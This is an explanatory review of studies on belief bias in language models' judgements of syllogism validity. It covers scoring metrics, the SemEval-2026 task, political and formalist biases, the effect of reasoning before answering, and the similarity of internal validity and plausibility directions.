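Comparing accuracy on all congruent items with accuracy on all conflict items can be misleading when the four kinds of item are not equally common. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) used this comparison in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* to test 14 models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. They wrote 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each: one with invented words such as "blargs", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. Each model answered all 160 items under four prompts and three settings for the randomness of its output. One of the prompts asked for step-by-step thinking, so not all of the answers were direct.

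Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate on congruent items, and the average advantage was 10.8 percentage points. More accurate models tended to have a smaller advantage. It was below 2 points for the four best, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and reached 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

The dataset's totals imply that it has 18 valid and 20 invalid items with plausible conclusions, and 58 valid and 64 invalid items with implausible ones. The "implausible" groups are larger because they include the items with invented words, whose conclusions are neither plausible nor implausible. A program that always answered "invalid" would get 64 of the 82 congruent items right (78%) but only 20 of the 78 conflict items (26%), so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points.

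Poddar and colleagues also report each model's precision (the share of accepted arguments that were valid) and recall (the share of valid arguments that it accepted). We can use these to calculate how often each model accepted valid and invalid arguments, and then the advantage it would have had on congruent items if plausibility had made no difference. The last column of the table gives this advantage in percentage points.

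| Model | Congruent accuracy (%) | Conflict accuracy (%) | Reported advantage | Advantage expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments, and this low acceptance rate explains nearly all of its apparent belief bias. A low acceptance rate also explains all of the Qwen model's advantage on congruent items, since it accepted 43% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. Gemma 3 27B may well have had an ordinary belief bias of around 11 points, although it scored 14 points lower on congruent items than on incongruent ones, which looks like a reversed bias. It accepted most arguments, valid or invalid,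 and that alone should have put it 25 points behind on congruent items.

Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula does not have this problem, because it compares arguments of the same validity and gives each kind of item equal weight. A program that always answers "invalid" gets a CE of 0. The low figures for the best models are also reliable, because a model that answers at least 99% of all items correctly can show little bias.

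A dataset with only one kind of item can be misleading too. In *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2026) tested models on Japanese syllogisms that are valid but have implausible conclusions. GPT-5-mini got up to 99.7% right and Qwen3-32B about 99%, compared with around 80% for the older GPT-4o. Several earlier models specialised in Japanese scored below 60%. The researchers attribute robustness more to training in explicit reasoning than to model size or knowledge of Japanese.

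Every one of these items is a valid argument with an implausible conclusion, so a model that always answered "valid" would score 100%. The best models' high scores therefore show that they accepted valid arguments despite implausible conclusions, but not that they would have rejected invalid arguments for plausible ones. GPT-4o's 20% error rate could come from belief bias or from a general reluctance to call arguments valid.

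### Partisan conclusions

A model's political preferences could also influence how it judges an argument. *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements* (Gubelmann and Karray, 2025) uses pairs of arguments that are logically equivalent but favour opposite parties. One argument concluded that the Republican Nikki Haley is a better politician than the Democrat Kamala Harris, because every Republican politician is superior to every Democratic one. Its counterpart swapped the parties and the names. Replacing "superior" with "taller" in the premise made either argument invalid. The dataset also included arguments whose premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and a German version about Swiss politics.

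Their measure of bias starts from the errors on each side. It takes the number of invalid arguments that a model accepted, minus the number of valid ones that it rejected, for right-leaning arguments. It then subtracts the same quantity for left-leaning arguments and divides by the number of arguments on one side. Since both sides have equally many valid arguments, this simplifies to

bias = acceptance rate for right-leaning arguments − acceptance rate for left-leaning arguments.

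The score therefore works like CE, with political leaning in place of plausibility. A score of −6% means a model accepted left-leaning arguments 6 percentage points more often.

Across 16 model configurations in English, the average bias was −6% without solved examples in the prompt, −3% with eight examples and −4% with 32. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B had some of the largest biases, up to −12%, while GPT-4o stayed between −2% and +1%. In German, the average moved from −3% to +1% as the number of examples rose. These effects are small compared with a CE of 0.35, which corresponds to 35 percentage points. The models could write at any length before answering, which may have reduced the bias.

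A control experiment replaced the politicians with chess and poker players. Without examples, the models favoured chess players by 7 points, a gap as large as the political bias. With 32 examples this preference almost vanished, but the political bias remained. Gubelmann and Karray conclude that the political bias in English is moderate but firmly rooted. The chess result suggests that without examples almost any difference in content can slightly sway a model's judgement.

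Adding an irrelevant premise lowered accuracy far more. An extra premise cannot make a strictly valid argument invalid, but when the researchers added "the sun rises every day", accuracy on valid arguments was only about 20% without examples and about 60% with 32 examples. A model that misjudges arguments for many reasons will also misjudge political ones, mostly for reasons unrelated to politics.

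*DERELAB* (2026) tested models for a related bias, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to keep an earlier belief despite contrary evidence. It found a statistically significant bias in 17 of 19 combinations of a model and a type of reasoning. The tasks used rules that allow exceptions, so the results concern how models update their beliefs, not how they judge strict validity.

### The SemEval-2026 competition

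SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language processing. For Task 11 in 2026, teams built systems to judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of plausibility. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that all canines are mammals. The correct answer is "invalid", although the conclusion is true. The main part of the task used English, and other parts added irrelevant premises or covered eleven more languages.

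The organisers use "content effect" for something broader than CE as defined above. Their score is the average of two parts, both in percentage points. One is the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible items of the same validity, which measures the influence of plausibility. The other is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid items of the same plausibility, which measures a preference for one answer. Both parts use absolute differences, so the score cannot be negative.

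The two definitions can agree for a model with a strong belief bias. For example, both parts of the SemEval score come to 34.8 when calculated from the accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B. The definitions give different results for a system that gives one answer too often, regardless of plausibility. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) reports such a case, a version of the system in which a language model translated each argument and a logic solver then made every decision. Translation mistakes usually made valid arguments look invalid. The system got 50.5% of plausible and 53.9% of implausible valid arguments right, compared with 98.0% and 97.2% of invalid ones. Plausibility changed accuracy by only about 2 points on average, yet the system's SemEval content effect was 26.28. Its CE by Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula would be about −0.02.

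The organisers first planned to rank systems by accuracy divided by content effect, a ratio that has no value when the content effect is zero. The competition used a combined score instead,

score = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

with accuracy in per cent and CE as the organisers define it. A perfect system gets 100. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, achieved this by having their system look up each argument's form in a table of the 24 valid ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small Qwen model on arguments with abstract placeholders in place of real things. It reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15. Since ln(3.15) is 1.147, its score was 96.34 / 2.147 = 44.86, less than half of a perfect score for about seven errors on 191 test items.

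Kartáč and colleagues object that much of this penalty is noise. Consider an unbiased system that has the same chance a of being right on every item. With N items in each of the four groups, its measured accuracy in a group varies by chance with a standard deviation of 100√(a(1 − a)/N) points. The difference between two groups has a standard deviation √2 times as large. If that difference is roughly normal with mean zero, its average absolute size is its standard deviation times √(2/π). The expected content effect of an unbiased system is therefore

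E[CE] ≈ 200√(a(1 − a)/(πN)).

The English test set has about 48 items in each of its four groups. For an unbiased system with 98% accuracy, the formula predicts a content effect of about 2.3, which reduces the score to about 45. A single error by an otherwise perfect system creates a content effect of about 1, because the error falls in only one group, and lowers the score from 100 to 58. The system by Li and colleagues had a smaller content effect than the 3.1 predicted for an unbiased system with the same accuracy, so its low score is not evidence of bias.

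Kartáč and colleagues also simulated many unbiased systems and compared them with the actual submissions. Only four submissions had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. The ranking among accurate systems therefore depended partly on which few items they happened to get wrong.

Comparisons of prompts need the same caution. Akinfaderin and Diallo tested 12 combinations of model and prompt on 200 items and found content effects from 3.49 to 13.71, with accuracies between 79.5% and 89.0%. An unbiased system with 85% accuracy would have an average content effect of 5.7 on 200 items, so the lowest values do not show that a prompt reduced bias.

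Bertolazzi and colleagues keep the signs of the differences, which removes part of the problem because the expected CE of an unbiased system is then zero. Chance still matters in small samples. With 48 items in each group and 98% accuracy, the signed score has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a belief bias of that size would be hard to detect.

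## What reasoning before answering changes

In many of the experiments so far, models answered directly. When a model reasons in writing first, belief bias on syllogisms usually shrinks, and in several models it almost disappears. Reasoning helps less reliably on other tasks, and models trained to reason make some different mistakes.

### Syllogisms with a chain of thought

Bertolazzi and colleagues gave their ten models the same syllogisms again and told them to think step by step. The content effect score (CE) fell from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B. The table shows percentage accuracy after reasoning.

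| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid, plausible** | 98.67 | 95.31 |
| **Valid, implausible** | 93.10 | 92.50 |
| **Invalid, plausible** | 86.64 | 99.10 |
| **Invalid, implausible** | 100.00 | 99.90 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, these percentages correspond to about 23 errors on the 384 test items. Sixteen were on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, such as the one about roses, and six were on valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Qwen3-14B still did worst on valid arguments with implausible conclusions, but its figures are less certain. The accuracies in the table imply a CE of 0.018, not 0.014, and the paper's appendix gives 0.017, though all of these scores are close to zero. The appendix also puts three of the model's six errors on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions.

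CE can fall even when plausibility influences a model as much as before. A model that distinguishes valid from invalid arguments more clearly makes fewer errors of every kind, so the same shift of criterion changes fewer of its answers. The signal detection formulas suggest that Qwen2.5-32B both distinguished the arguments better and shifted its criterion less. Its d′ rose from 2.93 to 3.33 for plausible conclusions and from 2.34 to 4.07 for implausible ones. Its criterion, relative to neutral, moved from −1.01 to −0.55 for plausible conclusions and from +0.89 to +0.55 for implausible ones. If only d′ had changed, CE would have fallen to about 0.19, so the smaller shift of criterion accounts for the rest of the drop. These estimates are as rough as the earlier ones, and the d′ of 4.07 depends on the correction for a group without errors.

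The other eight models varied more.

| Model | CE, direct | CE, after reasoning | Least accurate group after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | Valid, implausible (71%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | Invalid, plausible (89%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | Invalid, plausible (96%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | Valid, implausible (95%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | Valid, implausible (87%) |
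| Gemma3-4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | Invalid, plausible (83%) |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | Invalid, plausible (90%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | Invalid, plausible (94%) |

The bias has vanished or nearly vanished in five of the ten models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B. Their bias scores have standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.02, so none clearly differs from zero. These are small and medium-sized models from 2025, and Poddar and colleagues found almost no bias in stronger models from the same period, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On short syllogisms about familiar things, belief bias is no longer a general feature of models that reason before answering. Gemma3-12B still accepted about 10% of invalid arguments, whether or not their conclusions were plausible.

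Qwen3-32B had little bias to begin with, and reasoning did not reduce it. The model still rejected 13% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions and 1% of those with plausible ones. All the Qwen3 models were instructed to keep their thinking concise, which may have limited this one's performance.

Models also do not always reason when instructed to. Under two other wordings of the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered without intermediate steps, and its average CE over the three wordings was 0.226. Even when models do reason, their internal representations of validity and plausibility overlap about as much as they do without reasoning, and any explanation of the improvement must account for this.

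### A fast strategy and a slow one

In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain content effects as a competition between two strategies. Their account concerns transitive inference, which means working out how two items compare from how each compares with others. For example, if Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, then Leo is taller than Zoe.

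Most people have to work through the premises to see this, but they know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster. According to Russin and colleagues, long experience gives each familiar item a position in an ordered internal representation, such as one of size. The fast strategy, which they call geometric, compares the two positions in a single step, however far apart the items are. It works only for items whose order the person or model has already learned.

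The slow strategy, which they call algebraic, starts from one of the two items and follows the premises from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the other item or the end of the order. It works for new names, but it takes more steps when the items are further apart.

The strategies therefore make opposite predictions about distance, the number of premises that separate the two items. If the fast strategy compares positions with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, then at distance d

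P(correct) = Φ(d/σ).

With σ = 3, the value that Russin and colleagues use for illustration, accuracy rises from 63% for neighbours to 98% at distance 6. For the slow strategy, let L be the number of steps that a problem needs and K the number that the reasoner can take before having to guess. Then

P(correct) = ½ + ½ P(L ≤ K).

Greater distance makes L larger, so accuracy falls.

Both strategies give the same answer when the premises agree with what a reasoner already knows. If the premises reverse the familiar order, the fast strategy gives the wrong answer, and Φ(d/σ) becomes its error rate. Direct answers should therefore be worse than guessing, and worst for items that are furthest apart. Reasoning should correct them if it continues for enough steps.

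### Tests on networks, people and language models

Russin and colleagues first trained small networks from scratch, using the transformer design found in language models. One order of the items appeared in 20% of the training problems, so the networks came to expect it. The rest used 99 other orders. Of all the training problems, 90% included worked reasoning steps.

When the networks answered directly, they were almost always right if the premises matched the frequent order. If the premises reversed it, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing for all pairs of items that were not neighbours. For the same pairs, accuracy was roughly at chance when the premises were shuffled, so that they agreed with the frequent order half the time. When the networks could write up to eight reasoning steps before answering, accuracy on reversed orders recovered, and pairs further apart in the order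 needed more steps.

The recovery also depended on varied training. When every training problem used the same order, the networks did not learn to overcome it, even if almost all of the problems included worked reasoning.

In an experiment with 99 people, each question gave eight statements that ordered nine animals by weight and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. One group saw the real order and the other saw shuffled orders. In the shuffled group, accuracy for neighbouring animals was 95% when the correct answer agreed with reality and 76% when it did not. For animals further apart in the order, accuracy was 83–87% when the answer agreed with reality and 56–61% when it did not. Response times increased with this distance in the shuffled group but not in the real-order group.

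This experiment did not include fully reversed orders. In another experiment, 40 people learned an order of seven pictures and later saw premises that reversed it. They followed the new premises on 72.5% of questions, but less often when the pictures were further apart in the order. Unlike the networks that answered directly, people could reason before they responded, which may be why they mostly avoided the learned answer.

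The researchers also tested 22 open-weight language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on real orders such as countries by population and animals by body mass. The prompt told the models to rely only on the comparisons given. Averaged over different amounts of reasoning, accuracy was higher when the premises matched the real order than when they reversed it in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. In 98 of the 110, accuracy on reversed orders rose as the models were allowed more reasoning, up to 1,024 tokens. Models that knew the real order better did worse when the premises reversed it.

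The two strategies also seem to use different parts of a network. Russin and colleagues found the direction that encodes the learned order and erased it from the activations of the small transformers and Qwen3-32B. Both became worse at answering from memory, but their accuracy after reasoning stayed largely the same. In the small transformers, erasing the direction also removed the bias on reversed orders. The researchers then disabled the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that read the premises during reasoning. This harmed reasoning but had little effect on answers from memory.

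### From transitive inference to belief bias

If plausibility affects answers to syllogisms the way a learned order affects answers to transitive inference problems, belief bias should be strongest in direct answers and shrink with reasoning. Overcoming it should also take more reasoning when an argument has more steps. Bertolazzi and colleagues' results fit the first prediction. The second remains open because Russin and colleagues tested only transitive inference, and Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogisms all had two premises.

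The account also explains why people show more belief bias when they have little time. It explains less easily why some participants in Evans and colleagues' experiments reasoned aloud from the premises and still showed the bias. Russin and colleagues suggest that content can also interfere with the slow strategy. They argue that reasoning is itself a learned skill and may fail on problems too different from those the reasoner has practised.

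Another difference, which may matter more, is that the premises of a transitive problem of this kind always settle the question, so the slow strategy ends with an answer that can replace the fast one. The premises about roses and flowers neither establish the conclusion nor rule it out. A reasoner who works through them finds no proof and has to recognise that this makes the argument invalid. Belief can influence the answer again at that point, as the misinterpreted necessity account says it does in people. Qwen2.5-32B's results fit this explanation, since most of its remaining errors were on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. The results for Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B do not fit it, since most of their remaining errors were rejections of valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

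### Textbook logic and everyday inferences

A model could avoid belief bias by applying formal rules strictly, but those rules do not always match how people use words such as "if", "or" and "may". Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models on 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. In six of the patterns, textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. The last two columns show the percentage of answers that matched everyday judgement. The four "reasoning models" were trained to reason at length, while the three "other models" were only instructed to reason step by step.

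| Example of the pattern | Everyday answer | Textbook answer | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | No | Yes | 1.3 | 40.0 |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie. | No | Yes | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake. | Yes | No | 36.3 | 80.0 |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining. | Yes | No | 58.8 | 96.7 |
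| You may take the train, so you may also not take it. | Yes | No | 16.3 | 38.3 |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining. | Yes | No | 2.5 | 41.7 |

On the four patterns where the two standards agree, the reasoning models made no errors. Where the standards disagree, they usually gave the textbook answer. Ozeki and colleagues call this formalist bias and measure it on the 120 disputed items as

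FB = share of textbook answers − share of everyday answers.

The reasoning models scored between 0.36 and 0.75. The other models scored between −0.41 and −0.12 when they reasoned step by step.

The score can also reflect a preference for "yes" or "no". The textbook answer is "no" on 80 of the disputed items and "yes" on 40, so always answering "no" would score +0.33 and always answering "yes" would score −0.33. Such a preference cannot explain the reasoning models' scores, because they accepted most of the inferences that only textbook logic allows. It may explain much of the −0.41 for Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 93% of the inferences that sound natural but also 75% of those that sound absurd.

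Training a model to reason seems to matter more than having it write out its reasoning. Two of the reasoning models have counterparts built from the same base models without that training, and in both pairs only the reasoning model favoured the textbook. Asking the three other models to reason step by step moved one further from the textbook and one closer to it, and left the third almost unchanged.

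A model with formalist bias could also have belief bias. The experiment did not compare plausible and implausible conclusions within each pattern, so it does not rule out that a model favours textbook rules and still accepts some arguments because it believes their conclusions. Formalist bias is also different from reversed belief bias, which would mean accepting arguments less often when their conclusions are plausible. That would make CE negative, and none of the ten models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested had a clearly negative score after reasoning.

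The reasoning models favour a particular interpretation of the words. In textbook logic, "you may have cake or fruit" can be true when only fruit is allowed, so it does not follow that you may have cake. In ordinary speech, the sentence offers a choice, so that conclusion does follow. Both answers are defensible when the question is only whether one statement follows from another.

The models' reaction to clearer instructions still suggests a bias. When told to use strict formal logic, all four reasoning models scored at least 0.86. When told to answer as people naturally would, two of them reached about −0.5, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b only fell to about zero, so they still gave the textbook answer about half the time. However, Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday answers from the literature on logic and language and did not check them against the judgements of many people,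 so ordinary speakers might not score −1 on these items either.

### Where reasoning does not help

Reasoning does not always lead a model to abandon an earlier answer. In *DERELAB*, a model receives facts one at a time and decides after each one whether a conclusion still holds. The benchmark measures confirmation bias as the model's accuracy on facts that support its current "yes" minus its accuracy on facts that defeat it. On rules with exceptions, Qwen3-32B's confirmation bias was 0.670 when it answered directly and 0.008 in its thinking mode.

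GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, but it scored 0.668. It classified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, yet gave the right answer after only 20.3% of them. It scored 0.003 on a different task, about properties that pass from a class to its members. The items used invented words, so the models were repeating their earlier answers rather than relying on knowledge of the world.

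Reasoning can also bring in world knowledge that is irrelevant to the question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes even if X is false. In 42.9% of a sample of reasoning texts, the models mainly checked whether X was true. When X was false, the models answered correctly in 25.1% of these cases and 75.8% of the others.

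Fact-checking causes at least some of these errors, as changing the prompt's instructions about it showed. With four phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false claims was 48.3% under the original prompt. It rose to 80.7% when the prompt forbade fact-checking and fell to 37.2% when the prompt required it.

Belief bias resembles judging whether a claim is true instead of answering the question asked. If a model checks during its reasoning whether a syllogism's conclusion is true, that check could therefore bias its verdict on validity. Nguyen and Salim did not test judgements of validity, so this is only a possible cause of the belief bias that remains after reasoning.

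In one case, more reasoning greatly lowered a model's score on logical questions. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four logical rewordings of each. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high". High effort helped with several kinds of problem. For example, the model got all five versions right for 98% of questions about conditional fallacies, up from 84%. For syllogisms this share stayed at 94%. But on 250 questions about "all" and "some", accuracy fell from 98.0% to 52.4%. In all 119 errors at high effort, the model answered "Cannot be determined".

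Existential import could explain this. If the labels are based on traditional logic's assumption that every class has members, "Cannot be determined" could be the correct answer under modern logic. Zang and colleagues found that the earlier GPT-5 consistently applied the modern standard, and a shift towards that standard with more reasoning would resemble the formalist bias.

The distribution of the errors does not fit this explanation well. The model answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 original questions, 26 of the 50 that negated the question, 26 of the 50 that reworded the quantifier, and 38 of the 50 that used a double negation. It gave that answer to only five of the other 50 questions, most of which replaced "all S are P" with its contrapositive, "whatever is not P is not S". None of these changes should normally affect whether a class has members, so a dispute about empty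 classes should have affected all the versions about equally.

Gu and Chen attribute the errors to excessive caution. They do not discuss existential import, and their paper does not reproduce any of the "all" and "some" questions, so readers cannot check the labels against modern logic. Existential import may account for some of the drop, but it does not explain why the double negations produced so many more errors than the contrapositives.

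## How models represent validity and plausibility

A model's answers show that the plausibility of a conclusion can change whether it judges an argument valid, but not where in the model this happens. The model may represent "valid" and "true" in much the same way. To test this, Bertolazzi and colleagues found a direction for each property in all ten of their models and compared the two. The directions are similar, and each can change answers about the other property. It is less clear that this similarity causes belief bias, because both tasks require the model to approve or reject something, and the directions may have little else in common.

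### Finding the two directions

The models did two tasks. In the first, they judged whether the 1,280 syllogisms from the behavioural tests were valid. In the second, they judged whether 1,056 different conclusions from the same material, each presented alone, were true. The two prompts had nearly the same wording. The first told the model to say "valid" if the conclusion followed and "invalid" otherwise, and the second told it to say "true" if the statement was true in the real world and "false" otherwise.

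At each layer, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and calculated

v_validity = μ_valid − μ_invalid and v_plausibility = μ_true − μ_false,

where each μ is the mean activation over all the items that received that answer. The model's own answers decide which class an item belongs to, whether or not they are correct. If a model calls the argument about roses valid, that argument counts towards μ_valid. The researchers chose this method because they wanted to capture what the model itself takes to be valid or true. The resulting validity direction therefore separates arguments that the model accepts from arguments that it rejects, which is not quite the same as separating valid from invalid ones.

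To check that the directions influence answers, the researchers steered the models with them. They added the vector when the model's original answer was "invalid" or "false" and subtracted it when the answer was "valid" or "true", so they always pushed against the original answer. Steering power is the share of answers that changed,

SP = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ′ᵢ ≠ ŷᵢ],

where ŷᵢ is the original answer to item i, ŷ′ᵢ is the answer after steering, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ and 0 if they do not. In early layers steering power was close to 0 for both directions. In some late layers it was close to 1, so a single vector could reverse almost every answer. This was true whether the model answered directly or reasoned first.

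### What a cosine of 0.6 means

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors v and w point the same way:

cos θ = (v · w) / (|v| |w|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering.

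Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6 overlap a good deal but are far from identical. The angle between them is about 53°. If both vectors have length 1, each has a component of length 0.6 along the other and a component of length 0.8 perpendicular to it. The first makes up 36% of the squared length (0.6²) and the second 64% (0.8²).

Two tasks could produce similar directions just because they share vocabulary, have similar prompts and allow two answers. This makes random directions too easy a standard, since the cosine between two of them in 5,000 dimensions would be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore added two control tasks. In one, the model decided which of two terms from the syllogisms was more general, and in the other, whether a request was harmful. The cosines with the validity direction were 0.10 to 0.13 for one control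 and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

For comparison, two directions for the same concept can differ when they come from differently worded prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) used differences of means to find directions for whether a prompt announces an evaluation. In ten small models, directions from different items with the same prompt wording had an average cosine of 0.9995. When the wording differed, the average was 0.37, or 0.35 at the last token.

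By that standard, 0.6 is high for two concepts that are supposed to be different. But Noël studied other models and another concept, and the result also shows how strongly such directions depend on the prompt. The parallel wording of the validity and plausibility prompts may have made their directions more similar. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt about harmful requests has the same structure and gave a low cosine. A high cosine also doesn't establish that a probe for one property will detect the other, since ordinary cosine predicts such transfer poorly.

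### Steering one judgement with the other direction

Bertolazzi and colleagues then added the plausibility direction while the models judged validity, and the validity direction while they judged plausibility. Both directions changed the models' answers. In nine of the ten models, at least one layer had a steering power above 0.75 across tasks. In Qwen3-4B, the maximum was about 0.5. Qwen3-14B, which has less belief bias than Qwen2.5-32B, also had fewer layers in which steering worked across tasks.

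A plausibility vector with a cosine of only 0.6 to the validity direction can reverse most answers about validity because steering adds the whole difference between two class means. If the model's answer depends on an activation's position along the validity direction, and the boundary lies halfway between the means, then an average "invalid" item needs to move only half the difference between the means to become "valid". A plausibility vector as long as the validity vector moves it 0.6 of the difference, which is just enough. A vector with a cosine of 0.13 would fall well short.

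This experiment shows that the plausibility direction can change a model's verdict on an argument, but not that a plausible conclusion normally moves the activations as far along this direction as the experiment does when a model judges validity. The vector comes from another task, in which the model was about to answer "true" or "false", and it keeps the full strength it had there.

### Similarity and the size of the bias

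If the overlap causes belief bias, models with more similar directions should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with a regression on 57 data points. Ten models, three wordings of the prompt and two styles of answering would give 60, but the researchers left out three cases in which small models mostly ignored the instruction to reason. The result was

CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 × direct,

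where "direct" is 1 for direct answers and 0 for answers after reasoning, and similarity is the average cosine over layers with a steering power above 0.75. With a similarity of 0.6, the equation predicts a content effect score (CE) of 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 after reasoning.

The coefficient for similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.10 to 1.01. The 57 points also come from only ten models in three families. The three Qwen2.5 models had the highest CE scores when they answered directly. The regression gave each model its own baseline but did not include model family. A trait of the Qwen2.5 family that raised both similarity and bias could therefore produce much of the correlation.

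The way the researchers defined the classes could also contribute to the correlation between bias and the similarity of the two directions. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, 67% of the test arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The difference between the two classes' mean activations therefore includes some of the difference between plausible and implausible conclusions. A more biased model has a larger imbalance, so its validity direction will resemble its plausibility direction more closely. Part of the correlation could then arise because bias makes the directions more similar.

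However, this effect cannot explain most of the similarity. The imbalance nearly disappeared after Qwen2.5-32B reasoned, when the shares of plausible conclusions were 53% and 49%. If the imbalance had been the main source of the similarity, the cosine should have dropped sharply, but across the ten models the similarity did not differ significantly between direct answers and answers after reasoning (p = 0.625).

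That last result also seems to conflict with the view that the overlap causes the bias, since reasoning removes most of the bias but leaves the overlap in place. The distance between the activations and the boundary separating "valid" from "invalid" may explain how both could be true. In a three-dimensional projection of Qwen2.5-32B's activations, many items lay near the boundary when the model answered directly. After reasoning, they formed tighter groups further from it. Plausibility could then still shift the activations in the same direction, but the shift would change fewer answers.

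This can explain only part of the drop in bias, because the signal detection estimates suggest that the model's criterion also shifted less after reasoning. Plausibility therefore also seems to have less effect on the model's answers, which the similarity of the directions does not explain. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined only the last token before the answer, and they suggest following both representations through the whole chain of thought.

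### Validity or approval?

"Valid" and "true" are both words of approval. Just before a model writes either word, its late layers may represent a general verdict, something like "accept" or "reject", regardless of the question. The validity and truth directions would then be similar even if the model had computed validity and truth separately. Steering across tasks would also succeed, because adding "accept" to the activations should turn "invalid" into "valid" and "false" into "true".

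The control tasks do not exclude this explanation, because in neither does the model accept or reject a claim. One task contrasts "more general" with "more specific", and neither answer is a better verdict on a pair of terms. The task about harmful requests is a partial exception, because the model had to answer "harmful" if a description applied and "harmless" otherwise. The researchers' direction points towards "harmless", so a general signal for "the description applies" should give it a negative cosine with validity. The order in which the paper lists its results suggests that the negative values do belong to this task. They are small, though, so such a general signal can explain only a little of the 0.6. To explain more, an "accept" verdict would have to be specific to claims and arguments.

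Other research makes such a verdict plausible. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. They used pairs of statements that differed in one detail, which made one true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement shrank the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

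Ahmad and colleagues selected as candidates the neurons that most strongly raise or lower the scores of words for truth and falsity. Many of these neurons had no effect on the verdict or worked against it, so a neuron's effect on word scores does not reveal its role. The experiment did not include validity, but repeating it on syllogisms would show whether the neurons that carry "true" also carry "valid".

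Instructions can also change truth directions. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that telling a model to judge whether statements are correct significantly alters the geometry of its truth probes and how well they generalise. They also found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. The truth direction found when a model is about to answer "true or false?" may therefore differ from the one that represents a conclusion's plausibility while the model is judging an argument.

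The results on reasoning fit better with the model representing a general verdict than with it confusing validity and plausibility. Both directions are measured just before the answer, when the model has already reached a verdict by whatever means. If chain of thought improves the verdict, the bias will shrink, but the model will still represent "accept" in the same way.

The verdict could still contribute to belief bias. If reading a plausible conclusion automatically prompts some degree of "accept", and the same signal also expresses "valid", then belief can influence the validity judgement through that signal. Models that represent the two verdicts more separately would be less affected, as the regression suggests. To test this explanation, researchers could ask whether an argument is flawed, so that "yes" means invalid, and check whether the direction for validity still resembles the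 one for truth. They could also measure how far plausible conclusions move activations along the plausibility direction when the model has only judged validity, comparing arguments with the same validity and the same answer.

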